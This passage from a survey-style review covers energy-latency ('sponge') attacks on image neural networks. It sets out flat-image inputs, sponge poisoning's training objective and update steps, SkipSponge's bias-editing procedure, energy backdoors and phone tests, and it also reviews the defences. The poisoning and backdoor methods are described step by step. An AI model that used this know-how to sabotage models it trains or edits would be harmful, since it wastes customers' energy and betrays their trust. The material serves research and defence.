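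Near-uniform pictures produced the densest activations on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and MobileNet. On ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161, the genetic algorithm's pictures produced higher densities, but only by 0.003 to 0.005. Optimisation had a clear advantage only on DenseNet-201, where L-BFGS reached a density of 0.556, compared with 0.530 for near-uniform pictures. The densest photographs produced denser activations than the L-BFGS pictures on the ResNets and MobileNet, but less dense ones on every DenseNet. This fits the earlier observation by Shumailov and colleagues that natural photographs are harder to beat on ResNets.

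The small differences in the table depend partly on how well the older attacks ran. The re-implemented L-BFGS attack produced densities that differed from the published ones by 0.023 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.050 across the networks, which is more than the gap between most of the columns. On ResNet-18, however, the original L-BFGS images had a density of 0.685, so the near-uniform images have a higher density than either version.

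Flatness does not fully explain density. The densest classes on ResNet-18 are howler monkeys and greenhouses, which usually don't have plain surfaces. Müller and Quiring caution that other kinds of images might be as dense as flat ones, or denser.

### Minutes, seconds and other networks

The two older attacks took more than 20 minutes per picture. Selecting photographs took 0.01 minutes per picture on ResNet-18 and 0.13 minutes on the two largest DenseNets. These figures are the time for one pass through the whole photograph collection divided by the 100 pictures selected, so the full selection took about 1 to 13 minutes. Generating a near-uniform picture took 0.00 minutes when rounded to two decimal places.

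At the hypothetical 100 watts used earlier, selecting a photograph for ResNet-18 takes the attacker about 60 joules, compared with 165,000 for an L-BFGS picture. If the photograph adds about as much energy per classification as the L-BFGS picture, the victim's extra energy use exceeds the attacker's after tens of thousands of classifications instead of about 100 million. A near-uniform picture needs far fewer. Each picture still wastes very little energy per classification, but the attacker no longer has to use more energy than the victim wastes.

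Both kinds of picture also raised density on networks other than the one the researchers had selected or tuned them for, as the explanation predicts, since all seven networks contain batch normalisation followed by ReLU. Near-uniform pictures are tuned to the original network only in their average brightness, which hardly matters. A blind attacker can therefore send blank pictures, whereas L-BFGS pictures had been less dependable on other networks.

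The test of transfer is still narrow. All seven networks came pretrained from the same library and were trained to classify the same photographs, so their thresholds may be more alike than those of networks trained elsewhere.

### Density is not energy

Müller and Quiring measured the density after the ReLUs and relied on the link between density and energy reported by Shumailov and colleagues. Gu and colleagues call flat pictures "free" sponge examples and credit Müller and Quiring with showing that a network's range of sparsity limits how much its energy use can rise. That limit follows from how zero-skipping works, but Müller and Quiring did not measure how much energy a flat picture uses.

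In *Energy-Latency Attacks*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) later estimated the energy used under several attacks on ResNet-18 and MobileNet v2. Each model was trained on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, two collections of small photographs. The table shows the change in estimated energy compared with ordinary test pictures, calculated from their results.

| Network and training pictures | Genetic algorithm | L-BFGS | Near-uniform pictures |
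|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | +1.3% | +0.1% | +2.2% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | +1.7% | −5.3% | +3.1% |
| MobileNet v2, CIFAR-10 | −0.1% | −0.6% | −1.3% |
| MobileNet v2, Tiny ImageNet | −0.4% | −4.0% | +0.5% |

On ResNet-18, the near-uniform images used the most energy of the three kinds. They also used more than images from the sparsity attack, which increased energy use by only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Although the sparsity attack and L-BFGS ran on the same networks, the comparison doesn't show which objective is better, because only the sparsity attack had to limit its changes and preserve the label.

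Near-uniform images took less energy to process than ordinary ones on the CIFAR-10 version of MobileNet. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues do not examine the batch-normalisation thresholds, but the result would make sense if training had left that network with fewer negative thresholds. Whether near-uniform images raise or lower energy use depends on learned values, so an attacker cannot assume they will raise it.

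MobileNet also shows that a higher density after the ReLUs does not always mean higher energy use, even in a simulation. The genetic algorithm's pictures raised this density from 0.646 to 0.657 on the CIFAR-10 version and from 0.628 to 0.645 on the other, yet the estimated energy fell slightly in both cases. The share of non-zero values across the whole network, including those that never pass through a ReLU, also fell slightly.

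On ResNet-18, Shumailov and colleagues found that simulated energy rose by 3.1 per cent when density rose by 0.089. The near-uniform pictures in the ImageNet test raised density by 0.118. If energy grows in proportion, they would use about 4 per cent more than an average photograph. That is more than the optimised pictures added in the original experiments, but far below the 14.8 per cent that losing every zero would add on this network.

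### Flat pictures without an attacker

Blank or nearly blank pictures are common. Müller and Quiring mention underwater photographs of marine life and pictures with a lot of sky. A security camera in fog, or one with its lens covered, would presumably produce even flatter ones. For several of the networks tested, the most effective average brightness for the attack was zero, so a completely dark frame should use close to the most energy of any input found so far. On a chip that skips zeros, an engineer who plans battery life around typical photographs could underestimate consumption for a camera that runs in the dark at night, although only by a few per cent on these figures. Dark frames would also cause false alarms in a monitor that looks for unusually dense activations.

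This explanation applies to networks that combine batch normalisation with ReLU. Many newer networks, including most Transformers, use layer normalisation, which calculates the average and spread for each input separately. This spreads out values bunched closely around zero, so a fixed shift can no longer lift them all above zero. Many of these networks also use GELU, which leaves few exact zeros to remove. Merging batch normalisation into the preceding convolution, as is common before deployment, doesn't remove the effect, because the merged layer computes the same numbers and the zeros fall in the same places.

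The same insight can also save energy. If a network will mostly process flat pictures, further training on such pictures might adjust its thresholds to suit them. Müller and Quiring tried this with a trained ResNet-18 and 2,510 flat ImageNet photographs. On 216 other flat photographs, activation sparsity rose by 4.5 per cent on average, and the negative thresholds moved slightly upwards, as expected if more values were being set to zero. Training on the same number of randomly chosen photographs brought no gain, so the improvement seems to come from the flat pictures rather than the extra training. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and they report neither the accuracy of the retrained network nor its energy use, so it is unclear whether the additional zeros would justify the retraining.

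## Sponge poisoning during training

Training sets a network's parameters, which determine how many of its activations are zero on an ordinary picture. Müller and Quiring used this to save energy by training a ResNet-18 further on flat pictures. An attacker who takes part in the training can instead make the network waste energy, which Cinà, Demontis and colleagues call sponge poisoning in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022). The attacker produces a model that is about as accurate as an honestly trained one but has dense activations on every input. The users' own pictures then cause the extra work, so nobody needs to send the model a special picture.

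Cinà and four colleagues, who work at universities in Venice, Cagliari and Genoa, posted the first version of the paper in March 2022 and revised it four times. The journal *Information Sciences* published it in 2025.

### How the attacker gets into the training

In the main scenario, a customer pays another company to train a model because the necessary hardware is too expensive. The customer provides the training pictures and may also specify the architecture, when to stop training, and a minimum accuracy. The customer then tests the trained model on pictures the company has never seen. If it passes, the customer runs it on a chip that saves energy by skipping zeros, but gets little of the expected saving. The attacker could be the company or someone who intercepts the exchange.

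An attacker can also poison a model through federated learning, in which many participants, such as phones, train copies of a shared model on their own data. In each round, a server sends the current parameters to some participants, collects their proposed changes and averages them into a new shared model. An attacker who controls a few participants controls only their part of the changes, so Cinà and colleagues tested an attacker who controls 5 or 15 per cent of the training updates.

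An attacker who uses sponge examples has to keep sending them, and an operator who logs queries could block someone who sends many similar ones. Sponge poisoning needs only some additional computation during training. If the attacker uses 5 per cent of the pictures, and the additional calculation for each takes as long as the ordinary one, training takes about 5 per cent longer. Gu and colleagues add that an attack delivered through training leaves no evidence in the inputs, so a filter that looks for suspicious pictures cannot detect it.

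### The objective and the two kinds of step

Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Sponge poisoning subtracts an energy term from it:

minimise  Σ<sub>(*x*,*y*) in *D*</sub> *L*(*x*, *y*, *w*) − *λ* × Σ<sub>(*x*,*y*) in *P*</sub> *E*(*x*, *w*)

*w* stands for the model's parameters, *D* for the training pictures *x* with their labels *y*, and *P* for the subset of *D* that the attacker uses. *L* is the ordinary loss, and *E* estimates how many activations are non-zero. Because of the minus sign, training favours parameters that keep more units active. *λ* (lambda) sets how much this counts compared with correct answers.

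The algorithm differs from ordinary training in a single step:

1. It starts from random parameters.
2. For each training picture, it calculates the gradient ∇*L*, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each parameter.
3. If the picture belongs to *P*, it also calculates ∇*E*, the same quantity for the energy term, and takes a sponge step: *w* ← *w* − *α* × (∇*L* − *λ* × ∇*E*).
4. If the picture doesn't belong to *P*, it takes a clean step: *w* ← *w* − *α* × ∇*L*.
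5. It goes through the training set many times (each pass is an epoch) and returns the final parameters.

The learning rate *α* sets the step size. Suppose a parameter has the value 0.50, with *α* = 0.1, ∇*L* = 0.2 and ∇*E* = 0.3. A clean step lowers it to 0.48. A sponge step raises it to 0.51 with *λ* = 1, and to 0.555 with *λ* = 2.5.

### Why the attack has to count units

For *E*, Cinà and colleagues first tried the Euclidean norm of each layer's activations, as Shumailov and colleagues had done for their L-BFGS images. It has the same flaw here, since a layer with fewer nonzero activations can score higher. For example, a layer with activations (4, 0, 0, 0) scores 4, while one with (1, 1, 1, 1) scores only 2.

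The attack worked poorly in the experiments. On two of the three image datasets, simulated energy use changed by between −5 and +0.3 per cent. On the third, a dataset of portraits called CelebA, the attack ruined one of the networks, VGG16. Its accuracy fell from 77 per cent to 19 or 27 per cent, depending on the share of updates the attacker controlled, and it used about a quarter less energy than the clean model.

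The same objective had at least raised the energy use of sponge pictures slightly. The difference may be because pixel values have a fixed range and an attacker who makes a picture can't change the parameters, which limits how large the outputs of active units can grow. During training, an attacker can make these outputs larger by scaling up the parameters behind them. This also conflicts with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each training step to keep the model from fitting its training pictures too closely. Cinà and colleagues suspect that this conflict pushed the model towards overfitting.

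Counting the active units avoids the conflict, because a tiny activation counts as much as a large one. But the exact count is useless for training by small steps. Doubling or halving an activation leaves it unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to move. Cinà and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation, in which an activation *φ* contributes

*φ*² / (*φ*² + *σ*)

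where *σ* is a small positive number. The energy term *E* adds up these contributions over all units in all layers. The table shows what a single activation contributes.

| Activation *φ* | *σ* = 0.1 | *σ* = 0.0001 | *σ* = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

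With *σ* = 0.0001, the layer (4, 0, 0, 0) scores almost exactly 1 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores almost exactly 4, which matches the work a zero-skipping chip has to do. Krithivasan and colleagues had used the tanh function for the same purpose in their attack on images.

A smaller *σ* makes the count more accurate but harder to optimize. The curve is steepest at √(*σ*/3), or about 0.006 for *σ* = 0.0001, and nearly flat for much larger or smaller activations. At *σ* = 10<sup>−10</sup>, the smallest value that Cinà and colleagues tried, the steepest point is at about 0.000006, and the curve is nearly flat for almost every activation. As expected, very small values weakened the attack. Large values also weakened it because they make the count too inaccurate. The attack worked best with *σ* between 10<sup>−6</sup> and 10<sup>−4</sup>.

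The curve is also flat at exactly zero, so the energy term doesn't directly push a unit that is switched off. It can still switch the unit on indirectly, because a convolutional filter has the same parameters at every position and for every picture. A change that strengthens the filter's output where it is barely active can lift it above zero elsewhere. This is also why sponge steps on a few pictures can make the activations dense for pictures the attacker has never seen.

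### How far the word "poisoning" fits

Despite its name, sponge poisoning leaves the training data unchanged, including the pictures and labels in *P*. The attacker changes only the step that training takes after processing a picture in *P*. Someone who can only add pictures to a training set therefore cannot take a sponge step. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave to future research the attacker who has a few training samples and cannot tamper with the algorithm.

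Later descriptions blur the difference between altering the training data and altering the updates. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes the attacker as controlling a fraction of the training data. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023), which reuses the algorithm for tests on devices, also gives the attacker a portion of the data, although its procedure changes the updates. The distinction matters for defense because screening the training pictures would not detect this attack, and a company that runs its own training on pictures from an untrusted source is not exposed to it.

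Sponge poisoning does count as poisoning in a broader sense of the word. In his doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, Cinà uses the term for tampering with either a model's training or the collection of its data. Researchers in federated learning name the two separately. For example, Guo, Wang and colleagues list "model and data poisoning attacks" in *Poisoning with A Pill*. Sponge poisoning is model poisoning in this vocabulary. It still requires access to the training, unlike the attack that te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2025) describe in *The SkipSponge attack*, which edits the parameters of a trained model.

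### Results in the simulator

Cinà and colleagues trained two classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG16, on three collections of pictures:

- CIFAR10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in 10 classes.
- GTSRB has photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, some of them much more common than others.
- CelebA has over 200,000 portraits of celebrities. The researchers sorted them into 8 classes by whether the person wears heavy make-up, is smiling and has their mouth slightly open.

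The researchers trained each model for 100 epochs. They chose *σ* and *λ* using only 100 images from each dataset, to represent an attacker with little data, and then tested the models on at least 10,000 others. The table gives the results for an attacker who controls 15 per cent of the updates. The poisoned accuracy and the increase in energy are for the larger *λ*, which is 2.5 for CIFAR10 and CelebA. On GTSRB, it is 5 for ResNet18 and 10 for VGG16.

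| Pictures and network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Energy ratio, clean | Energy ratio, *λ* = 1 | Energy ratio, larger *λ* | Energy increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 0.923 | 0.909 | 0.749 | 0.840 | 0.922 | 23% |
| CIFAR10, VGG16 | 0.880 | 0.879 | 0.689 | 0.811 | 0.894 | 30% |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 0.947 | 0.929 | 0.767 | 0.862 | 0.967 | 26% |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.708 | 0.817 | 0.956 | 35% |
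| CelebA, ResNet18 | 0.762 | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.947 | 0.978 | 46% |
| CelebA, VGG16 | 0.771 | 0.797 | 0.627 | 0.963 | 0.984 | 57% |

Energy use rose most for VGG16 on CelebA, by a factor of 1.57, which is close to the factor of 1.59 (1/0.627) expected if there were no zeros to skip. The smallest increases were for ResNet18 on CIFAR10, which used 12 per cent more energy with *λ* = 1 and 23 per cent more with *λ* = 2.5. With the larger *λ*, the attack removed between 66 and 96 per cent of the simulated chip's energy savings from skipping zeros.

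These increases are far above the 1 to 3 per cent that Shumailov and colleagues obtained with sponge images in the same simulator. An attacker who trains the network can move its thresholds, for example by raising the shifts in batch normalisation, while one who only makes an image has to search for an input that gets past as many of the fixed thresholds as possible.

The energy figures were all simulated rather than measured on a chip, and the simulator has the weaknesses described earlier, including the lack of a reliable model of time. Cinà and colleagues nevertheless list slower predictions among the effects of the attack. Predictions should slow down on a design like Cnvlutin, but on Eyeriss, which saves mainly energy, a poisoned model should take little longer than a clean one. The preprint also lists Google's TPU among the accelerators that have made neural networks cheaper to run,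 but a TPU doesn't skip zeros, so the attack doesn't make it do more multiplications.

Poisoning lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points, for VGG16 on GTSRB with 5 per cent of the updates poisoned. A customer with no clean model for comparison would probably not notice, as long as the model met the agreed minimum accuracy. On CelebA, all eight poisoned models were more accurate than their clean counterparts, by 2 to 3 points. Cinà and colleagues suggest that the energy term leads a model to use more units with smaller parameters, which would make its decisions smoother, but they don't test this explanation. The gain on CelebA is too consistent to look like chance, though it doesn't appear reliably on the other two datasets.

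A customer might also set a limit on energy use, but the attacker can meet it by choosing a smaller *λ*. For example, if the limit for ResNet18 on CIFAR10 were an energy ratio of 0.85, the model trained with *λ* = 1 would pass at 0.840, although it uses 12 per cent more energy than a clean one. To set a stricter limit, the customer would need to know the clean model's energy ratio, which ranges from 0.627 to 0.767 in the table, depending on the network and the images.

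### The share of updates and the strength of the push

Raising the attacker's share of the updates from 5 to 15 per cent changed the energy increase by at most 1.6 percentage points. The larger share gave a slightly smaller increase in five of the six cases with *λ* = 1, and a slightly bigger one in all six with the larger *λ*. By contrast, raising *λ* from 1 to 2.5 nearly doubled the energy increase for ResNet18 on CIFAR10.

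Part of the reason may be that clean steps don't undo sponge steps. The ordinary loss depends on whether the answers are right and has no term that rewards zero activations. Weight decay shrinks activations, but not necessarily to zero. A unit that a sponge step has switched on may therefore stay on through many clean steps if it doesn't make the answers worse.

This explains why a small share can be enough, but not why *λ* matters so much more than the share. The energy term in the objective is *λ* times a sum over the pictures in *P*, so tripling the number of pictures should have about the same effect as tripling *λ*.

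Batching could explain the difference. The algorithm processes one picture at a time, but the experiments used batches of 512, with one update per batch. If the researchers scattered the pictures in *P* at random, a batch would contain about 26 of them at a share of 5 per cent and about 77 at 15 per cent, and practically every batch would contain some. If the program also averaged the energy term over these pictures, the term's strength in each update would depend on *λ* and hardly at all on the share, which would match the results. It would also mean that an attacker using 5 per cent of the pictures had influenced almost every update, rather than only 5 per cent of them.

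The preprint doesn't make clear which of these happened. The difference doesn't matter for a company that controls the whole training run, but it does for federated learning, where Cinà and colleagues take the small effect of the share as evidence that an attacker who controls a few participants could succeed. In their experiments, they trained each model in one place, with no server or separate participants.

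A server that averages the changes from 100 participants would divide the energy term from 5 attackers by 20. The attackers could multiply their *λ* by 20 to compensate, but their updates would then stand out more to a server that filters unusual ones. Even 5 per cent is a lot to control in a large system. For an app with a billion installations, it would be 50 million phones. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that the malicious updates in existing model-poisoning attacks can cancel each other out across rounds. Sponge updates may suffer less from this, because they push towards more active units in every round.

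### Which layers change

The extra activations appear almost entirely after two kinds of operation, ReLU and max pooling. Convolutions in a clean model already give non-zero values nearly everywhere. Max pooling keeps only the largest value from each small block of activations. After a ReLU, a single active unit is therefore enough to make the pooled value non-zero. For example, (0, 0, 0, 0) becomes 0, but (0, 0.01, 0, 0) becomes 0.01.

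In ResNet18 on CIFAR10, the share of non-zero outputs rose from about 50 to 90 per cent at the first ReLU, but by only about 10 percentage points at the last. On CelebA, the share changed greatly at every ReLU. Cinà and colleagues suggest that larger images may make the attack more effective, since the CelebA images measured 64 × 64 pixels and the others 32 × 32.

The difficulty of the task may also affect how many zeros the attack can remove. A ReLU that never returns zero passes every value on unchanged. If every ReLU in a network without max pooling did this, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum for each class, which is too simple to classify most photographs well. A model therefore has to keep some zeros to stay accurate. In VGG16, the attack brought some ReLUs up to 100 per cent non-zero outputs. Sorting faces into 8 classes may need fewer ReLUs that return zeros than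 telling 10 kinds of animal and vehicle apart, which would let the attacker remove more zeros before accuracy suffers. The three datasets differ in too many ways to separate the effect of task difficulty from that of picture size.

### Repairing a poisoned model

A customer who discovers the problem can try to reverse it by training the model further with the opposite sign in front of the energy term:

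*w* ← *w* − *α* × (∇*L* + *λ* × ∇*E*)

This step favours parameters that leave more zeros. Cinà and colleagues applied it to the poisoned model with the highest energy ratio for each network and dataset. They trained each model for another 100 epochs, starting at a quarter of the original learning rate and again using the energy term on 5 per cent of the images.

| Pictures and network | Energy ratio, clean | Energy ratio, poisoned | Energy ratio, repaired | Accuracy, poisoned | Accuracy, repaired |
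|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 0.749 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.909 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR10, VGG16 | 0.689 | 0.894 | 0.713 | 0.879 | 0.855 |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 0.767 | 0.967 | 0.858 | 0.929 | 0.927 |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 0.708 | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.932 | 0.903 |
| CelebA, ResNet18 | 0.673 | 0.978 | 0.564 | 0.781 | 0.780 |
| CelebA, VGG16 | 0.627 | 0.984 | 0.555 | 0.797 | 0.787 |

On CIFAR10, the repair removed almost nine-tenths of the extra energy. On CelebA, the repaired VGG16 used 11 per cent less simulated energy than the clean model and was more accurate. Cinà and colleagues see this as a way to train energy-saving models from the start. However, the comparison favours the repaired model, because it had 200 epochs of training in total and the clean one had 100.

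The repair largely failed for VGG16 on GTSRB. It removed only 18 per cent of the extra energy, lowered accuracy by almost 3 points and left a model that used 29 per cent more energy than a clean one. The attack had used *λ* = 10, while the repair used a strength of 1, so the repair may have been too weak. Cinà and colleagues found that a stronger repair saves more energy but can make a model useless by switching off units that it needs. The repair also used a very small *σ* of 10<sup>−6</sup>, in the range where the smooth count becomes difficult to optimise. Better settings might have helped, but a customer would have to pay for the search.

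Cinà and colleagues argue that repairing a poisoned model costs as much as training a new one, so a customer should discard it. The design of their experiment almost guarantees this result, because the repair ran for as many epochs as the original training and also calculated the energy term. They write that a repair of only a few epochs leaves a model that uses more energy or is less accurate than a clean one, but they don't say how many epochs each model needed to reach acceptable energy use and accuracy. Repair probably costs less than a full training run for some of the models and possibly more for VGG16 on GTSRB.

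The preprint's conclusion goes further and calls the attack irreversible without complete retraining. Its own results for CIFAR10 and CelebA don't support this, since those repairs started from the poisoned parameters and largely worked. The abstract of the final version makes the milder claim that fine-tuning is too expensive for most users. Whether that is true depends on the size of the model. One modern graphics processor can easily train a ResNet18 on small photographs, and a customer who can do this had little reason to outsource the training. A customer who can't train a larger model also can't run 100 more epochs to repair it. They could hire a second company to do the repair, but would have to trust that company too.

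## Editing finished models and testing on devices

Sponge poisoning requires control over training, but an attacker who gets hold of a finished model can edit its parameters directly. te Lintelo and colleagues call their version of this attack SkipSponge. It first circulated in February 2024 as SpongeNet, and the final version appeared in September 2025. The attacker must know the model's architecture and parameters and have a small sample of its training data. The attacker could be a malicious employee, a company that trains models for others, or someone who downloads a public model, edits it and uploads it again.

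### Raising the biases

A bias is a number that a layer adds to every value in a channel, like the shift *β* in batch normalisation, so raising it leaves fewer zeros after the next ReLU. The attack has five steps:

1. Find the layers that produce zeros, which are mainly the ReLUs.
2. Mark the layer just before each of them as a target, and begin with the first one in the network.
3. Run a small sample of pictures through the model and record the values in each channel of the target layers.
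4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation for each channel, and sort the channels in each layer so that the one with the most negative mean comes first.
5. Raise that channel's bias by *α* standard deviations, then measure accuracy and simulated energy. If accuracy has fallen by more than a limit *τ*, undo the step and go to the next channel. Otherwise repeat until energy stops rising or the bias has gone up by two standard deviations.

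Suppose the values in a channel follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With *α* = 0.5, each step adds 0.2 to the bias.

| Total added to the bias | New mean | Share of values above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 7% |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 16% |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 69% |

Two steps add 0.4 in total, so a value of −0.3 becomes 0.1 and passes the ReLU. If the third step reduces accuracy too much, the attacker goes back to adding 0.4, which leaves 31 per cent of the channel's values non-zero, up from 7 per cent. Smaller steps wasted slightly more energy, but the attack took longer because every step needs another pass through the model.

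Most of the increase came from the first few layers, where each bias affects many activations. Accuracy also tended to fall to the permitted limit as soon as the program edited the first layer, which left little room for changes to later layers.

The attack needs very little data to choose its edits. On VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, edits chosen using 1 per cent of the training pictures raised energy use by 4.0 per cent, and edits chosen using five pictures raised it by 3.3 per cent. However, five pictures are too few to detect a 5-point loss of accuracy, so the attacker would need more labelled pictures to check for one.

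### Classifiers and image generators

te Lintelo and colleagues tested SkipSponge on classifiers and on models that produce pictures. StarGAN alters photographs of faces, for example by changing the person's age or hair colour. CGAN draws handwritten digits, and an autoencoder compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. For these models, the researchers replaced accuracy with SSIM, a measure of how similar two pictures look, and compared the attacked model's pictures with those of a clean model. A score of 100 per cent means that the pictures are identical.

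The table shows part of their results, with the accuracy of the clean classifiers in brackets. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. *τ* was 5 percentage points.

| Model and pictures | Energy, SkipSponge | Energy, sponge poisoning | Accuracy or SSIM, SkipSponge | Accuracy or SSIM, sponge poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, age | +4.8% | +1.5% | 95% | 84% |
| StarGAN, black hair | +5.3% | +1.4% | 95% | 84% |
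| CGAN, MNIST | +4.9% | +0.1% | 95% | 49% |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | +13.1% | +4.4% | 95% | 93% |
| Autoencoder, CIFAR-10 | +9.6% | +7.1% | 95% | 88% |
| VGG16, MNIST (99%) | +11.8% | +8.9% | 94% | 97% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 (91%) | +4.0% | +32.6% | 89% | 86% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (92%) | +3.0% | +22.6% | 87% | 91% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet (57%) | +1.4% | +24.8% | 52% | 54% |

SkipSponge increased energy use by 1.4 to 13.1 per cent across all the models. It did better than sponge poisoning on the image generators and autoencoders, but much worse on classifiers of colour photographs. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, SkipSponge raised energy use by 3.0 per cent and lowered accuracy by 5 points, while sponge poisoning raised energy use by 22.6 per cent and lowered accuracy by 1 point. When the researchers limited SkipSponge's accuracy loss to 1 point, energy use rose by 2.1 per cent.

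SSIM puts sponge poisoning at a disadvantage on the generators. SkipSponge starts from the clean model and stops before its pictures change much, while sponge poisoning trains a new model, which may draw different but equally realistic pictures. Te Lintelo and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. A score of 49 per cent for CGAN therefore doesn't necessarily mean its digits look bad.

All the energy figures come from an extended version of the simulator that Shumailov and colleagues wrote. Te Lintelo and colleagues point out that five accelerator designs cited in earlier work on sponge attacks, including SCNN and Cnvlutin, have never been manufactured. Eyeriss, by contrast, was manufactured. Te Lintelo and colleagues left sponge images out of the comparison because the complete code was not public and they had failed to reproduce the published results.

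### Detecting and undoing the edits

In VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, sponge poisoning raised the share of positive activations in every layer by 10 to 50 per cent, and in some places to over 99 per cent. SkipSponge left some layers unchanged and raised others by only a few percentage points. It also kept the average biases in every target layer closer to those of the clean model than sponge poisoning did. An owner who looks only at these statistics could easily miss the SkipSponge edit, but one who still has the original file can compare it directly with the edited one.

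te Lintelo and colleagues also asked people to judge pictures from StarGAN. Each of 47 participants saw 20 sets containing a picture from the clean model and one from each attacked model, and chose the attacked picture that looked more like the clean one. They chose SkipSponge in 87 per cent of cases, as did a second group of 16 people with a background in computer science. This shows that SkipSponge changes the pictures less, but an ordinary user has no clean version for comparison. The loss of accuracy in the classifiers may be a bigger risk for the attacker, since a customer can check it against the published figure for the original model.

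The usual defences against poisoning, which add random noise to the weights of the convolutional layers or clip extreme values, had almost no effect on the edited classifiers. The researchers then adapted these defences to lower the biases in the target layers, and allowed each defence to reduce accuracy by up to 5 per cent. They also tried fine-pruning, which here meant setting positive biases to zero and retraining for 5 per cent of the original number of epochs. The table shows how much of SkipSponge's extra energy remained.

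| Model and pictures | No defence | Negative noise | Clipping | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, age | +4.8% | +2.1% | −2.2% | +1.3% |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | +13.1% | +12.8% | +12.5% | +10.2% |
| VGG16, MNIST | +11.8% | +11.2% | +10.7% | +11.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | +4.0% | +0.4% | +1.5% | +1.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | +3.0% | +0.8% | −0.1% | +0.8% |

The adapted defences worked on the CIFAR-10 classifiers but barely helped on MNIST, where the attack had been strongest. Fine-pruning raised the accuracy of the edited ResNet-18 from 87 to 91 per cent while removing most of the extra energy use. On StarGAN, fine-pruning lowered SSIM from 95 to 84 per cent, close to the level where the researchers saw blurring and oversaturated backgrounds.

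None of these defences had much effect on sponge-poisoned classifiers of colour photographs, probably because sponge poisoning changes parameters throughout the network. Fine-tuning with a strong penalty on large parameters reduced the energy use of some models, but it always reduced their accuracy too. The longer repair that Cinà and colleagues tested had worked better on some sponge-poisoned models, but it took as many epochs as training a new model.

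### Extra energy on a trigger

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern chosen by the attacker. In *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues use a trigger to make a model waste energy. The attacker adds the trigger to some training pictures and trains the model to have dense activations on those pictures and sparse activations on the rest. A customer who measures energy use on ordinary pictures may find nothing wrong.

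The two aims conflict because the same filters process both kinds of picture. In their survey, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues report that existing backdoors raise the energy used on pictures with the trigger, but may also raise it on clean pictures, compared with a model without a backdoor. They attribute this to the model's limited capacity and to the difficulty of Tiny ImageNet, one of the datasets they used.

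Their figures also put an upper limit on the trigger's effect. On clean pictures, two backdoored models used an estimated 50.39 and 51.46 millijoules, with energy ratios of 0.863 and 0.878. Since the ratio can't exceed 1, a trigger could raise average energy use by at most 16 per cent in the first model and 14 per cent in the second. The attacker also has to get the trigger into the input each time.

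### Sponge-poisoned models on phones

In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, Zijian Wang and colleagues tested sponge poisoning on two phones, one with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 processor and one with an older Snapdragon 845. They trained MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 on CIFAR-10, using the energy term on 25 per cent of the pictures. An Android app then classified pictures continuously for 25 to 40 minutes. The phones started with a full battery and ran in flight mode with the screen at its dimmest.

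The newer phone's battery display showed that the clean MobileNetV3 used 16 per cent of the battery, while the versions with *λ* = 1, 10 and 20 used 17, 20 and 21 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack works on modern processors and that newer chips with better accelerators may be more vulnerable.

The app also recorded current, voltage and time, and these readings lead to a different conclusion. Multiplying power by time gives the energy for each run. (The paper labels the power in milliwatts, but multiplying its currents and voltages gives microwatts, which puts the newer phone at about 6 watts.) The table uses *λ* = 20 for MobileNetV3 and 10 for MobileNetV2.

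| Processor and network | Battery display, clean | Battery display, poisoned | Energy, clean | Energy, poisoned | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV3 | 16% | 21% | 15.9 kJ | 16.3 kJ | +2.3% |
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV2 | 16% | 20% | 12.7 kJ | 12.7 kJ | −0.4% |
| 845, MobileNetV3 | 16% | 18% | 6.7 kJ | 6.7 kJ | 0.0% |
| 845, MobileNetV2 | 14% | 16% | 5.4 kJ | 5.4 kJ | +0.2% |

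With *λ* = 10, the poisoned MobileNetV3 used about 5 per cent less energy on the newer phone than the clean model, although the battery display fell further. The display and the recorded current can't both be right. For the clean MobileNetV3, the current adds up to 23 per cent of the phone's 4,600 mAh battery, but the display showed a drop of 16 per cent. For the model poisoned with *λ* = 20, the figures are 23.5 and 21 per cent.

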